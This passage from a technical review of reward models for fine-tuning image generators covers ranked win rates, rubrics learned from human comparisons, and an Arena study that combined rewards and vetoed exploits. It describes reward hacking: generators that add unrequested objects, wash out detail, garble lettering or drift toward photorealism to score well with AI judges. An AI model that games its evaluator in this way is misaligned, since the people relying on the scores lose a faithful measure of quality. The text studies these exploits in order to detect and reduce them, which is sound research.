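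The arithmetic doesn't support that argument. If the judge ranks the four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalizing these gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 again, which cancels the wider spread. If the judge always prefers the slightly more saturated image, the generator gets the same push toward saturation as before.

Ranking limits the influence of outliers. In a group of eight images, one with an extreme score can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but with a strict ranking the top image has an advantage of only 1.53. A judge that sees two images together may also compare them more accurately than a scorer that rates each one separately.

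Wang and colleagues separated the effect of ranking from the effect of the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

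Training on UnifiedReward's scores made images unnaturally dark. Converting the scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening, so ranking can improve how images look. But the conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to the new judge added another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the judge, though no human test compared the images.

The method's UniGenBench score also fell only from 69.5 to 67.9 when Wang and colleagues reversed 10 percent of the verdicts at random. But this test doesn't cover consistent biases, the kind of error a generator can exploit. The added scoring time is moderate. With eight images per group, scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

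### Rubrics learned from comparisons

VisionReward uses rubric questions written by its researchers. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead has a vision-language model derive rules from 256 human comparisons. The model explains each choice, then turns the explanation into rules that could apply to other images. A vision-language model without further training then scores an image on each rule by the probability it assigns to the answer "yes".

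Many of these rules overlap or predict preferences poorly. Let $d_{ij}$ be how much higher rule $j$ scores the winner of comparison $i$ than the loser. The weights $w_j$ minimize

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| - \sum_i \log\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\, d_{ij}\Big)$$

The first term penalizes every nonzero weight, so rules that add little get a weight of exactly zero. The second term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The method keeps the rules with the largest positive weights, finds comparisons that they get wrong, and prompts the model to identify what they missed. It then adds the new rules to the list and repeats the selection.

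Qwen3-VL-8B, judging with the learned rules, scored 62.5 percent on the image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4 percent for HPSv3. Without the rules, the same judge scored only 26.5 percent when it rated images separately, mostly because of ties, and 58.0 percent with half credit for each tie. The rules helped Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger judge, less, raising its score from 70.8 percent in direct comparisons to 71.4 percent. HPSv3 still did better on its own test set, scoring 74.0 percent compared with 63.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B with the rules.

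To test whether rubrics reduce exploitation, Kao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added a person to the scene, and the image still got a high score. After training on the learned rules, it drew the objects as requested. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, the generator scored 61.0 before fine-tuning, 58.8 after training on HPSv3 and 62.7 after training on the learned rules.

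The learned selection explains only part of that difference. AutoRule, an existing method for writing rules, reached 62.1 with the same judge. On another benchmark, TIIF, the learned rules beat AutoRule by a wider margin, 71.6 to 69.1. In a human test, 30 annotators each chose the best of four images for 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained on the learned rules 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The published interval of 40.7 to 48.9 percent matches what 600 independent judgments would give, so it understates the uncertainty from using only 20 prompts.

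### The Arena study

Ban and colleagues combined several of these safeguards and tested the result with live human votes. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users, using different combinations of rewards. The table gives each version's win rate against its original generator, according to two AI judges. All the Ideogram-4 versions were also rewarded for accurate lettering, because training had made the model's lettering worse.

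| Reward | FLUX.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash | FLUX.2, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram-4, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena scorer only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.266 |
| Prompt checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 | – |
| Arena scorer and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.401 |
| Scorer, checklist and constraints | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.553 |
| The same with a veto on exploits | 0.635 | 0.567 | – |
| Average of the last two generators' weights | 0.660 | 0.572 | – |

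Tuned with the Arena scorer alone, FLUX.2-dev did about as well as the original according to Gemini, and Ideogram-4 did much worse. The tuned FLUX.2-dev made attractive images but increasingly left out things the prompt asked for.

#### Checklists and constraints

The reward for prompt fidelity is the share of yes-or-no questions about the image that Qwen3.6-27B answers yes during training. Gemini 3 Pro generated the questions from each prompt, 18 on average. Some depend on others. For example, if the image has no skull, the question of whether the skull is tiny automatically gets a no.

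Using the checklist alone made images worse by washing out detail. It worked much better when combined with the Arena scorer, but it could encourage the generator to add objects that make an item easier to recognize. For example, when a prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also drew a solid wooden horse on the table.

Constraint questions penalize such additions by checking, for example, whether the background is plain or whether the image is free of prominent objects that the user didn't request. But a prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest of the scene open, and a plain white background would be a poor response. So an AI classifier labeled each prompt strict, neutral or open, and the constraints counted only for strict prompts, about 31 percent of the total. Applying them to every prompt lowered the win rate from 0.642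 to 0.605. On 400 prompts, people agreed with the classifier 89.5 percent of the time about whether a prompt was strict.

As in DanceGRPO, each reward is standardized separately before they are added, here with equal weight.

#### Vetoing exploits

The researchers next examined 205 failures of the best generator trained with the scorer, checklist and constraints. They found two recurring exploits: garbled lettering and a drift toward photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. Qwen3.6-27B checks each image for garbled lettering. To detect the drift toward photorealism, it compares the image with the original generator's image for the same prompt, judging the pair in both orders.

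When a check finds an exploit, it removes any positive preference reward. If $z$ is the standardized score from the Arena scorer and $v$ is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

If an image contains the exploit, a score of +1.5 becomes 0, but a score of −0.4 stays the same. Images without the exploit keep their original scores.

Adding a reward for avoiding the exploits worked much less well than the veto, with a win rate of 0.526 compared with 0.635. With PickScore in place of the Arena scorer, the win rates were 0.419 and 0.571. The reward probably did worse because it gives the generator another score to exploit. If avoiding an exploit adds 1 and committing it subtracts 1, a dull image with a preference score of −0.8 gets +0.2, while an attractive image with a score of +0.9 and one garbled word gets −0.1. Training then favors the dull image,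 and a generator can avoid garbled words by drawing no lettering at all. With the veto, the dull image gets no bonus and stays at −0.8, while the flawed one gets 0.

The veto still doesn't make exploitation the worst option, since an exploiting image with a score of 0 can rank above a clean one with a negative score. It also didn't raise the overall win rate. The version without it reached 0.642, and the 95 percent intervals for the two versions overlap almost completely. The veto did change where the generator won, with clean lettering accounting for 9 percent of its wins, compared with 3 percent without the veto.

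Because the two generators tended to fail on different prompts, the researchers averaged their changes to the original weights. Out of 1,000 prompts, the generator without the veto clearly lost to the original on 204 and the one with the veto on 234, but both lost on only 92. The averaged generator reached 0.660, while averaging two versions from the same training run gave 0.644. The intervals for these figures overlap too.

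#### Human votes

In the blind votes on Arena, the averaged FLUX.2 gained 69 points over the original, and the version with neither the veto nor averaging gained 57. The 12-point difference is within the published margins of about 13 points, so the votes don't show that the veto and averaging helped. Ideogram-4 gained 20 points without either step.

These votes are the strongest evidence in this area that combining rewards can improve a current generator, as judged by people. But Arena's visitors also supplied the votes used to train the scorer and the prompts used for fine-tuning, so people elsewhere might see a smaller improvement.

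The comparisons between rewards are less certain. Each result comes from one training run, and the study covers only two original generators. The reported win rates are also somewhat too high because Gemini chose the best of five saved versions on the same 1,000 prompts used to measure them. On 791 other prompts, the averaged generator's win rate was 0.601, and the versions with and without the veto tied at 0.563. The judges can also disagree about the same images. For Ideogram-4 trained with the scorer and checklist, the win rate was 0.401 when judged by Gemini and 0.579 when judged by GPT-5.4.

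All six researchers are affiliated with Arena, which runs the leaderboard, so an independent replication would be valuable. The veto also covers only exploits that someone has already noticed. A generator trained under it may find a new one that no detector checks for, and people would have to inspect its images again.

### Whether generators can exploit rubric judges

A generator can also learn to satisfy a rubric judge without improving its images. The solid wooden horse, for example, made a toy easy for the judge to recognize but contradicted the prompt. The washed-out images from checklist-only training show that a generator can earn a high share of "yes" answers while its images get worse in ways the questions don't cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, lists AI judges and rubric grading among the settings where models exploit the evaluator,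 and warns that a reward from an AI judge includes that judge's blind spots.

Adding questions to the checklist can cover more faults, but it doesn't correct a judge that answers them wrongly. In Ban and colleagues' study, Qwen3.6-27B answers the checklist and looks for exploits, and the Arena scorer was built from the same model. If Qwen3.6-27B tends to overlook malformed hands, all of these rewards may miss them.

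Developers can test whether a generator has learned to exploit its judge by having people answer a sample of the rubric's questions about images from before and after fine-tuning. If cases where the judge answers "yes" and people answer "no" become more common after fine-tuning, it probably has. Ban and colleagues didn't have people audit their checklist questions. The test can't reveal faults that no question covers, so people still need to compare whole images.
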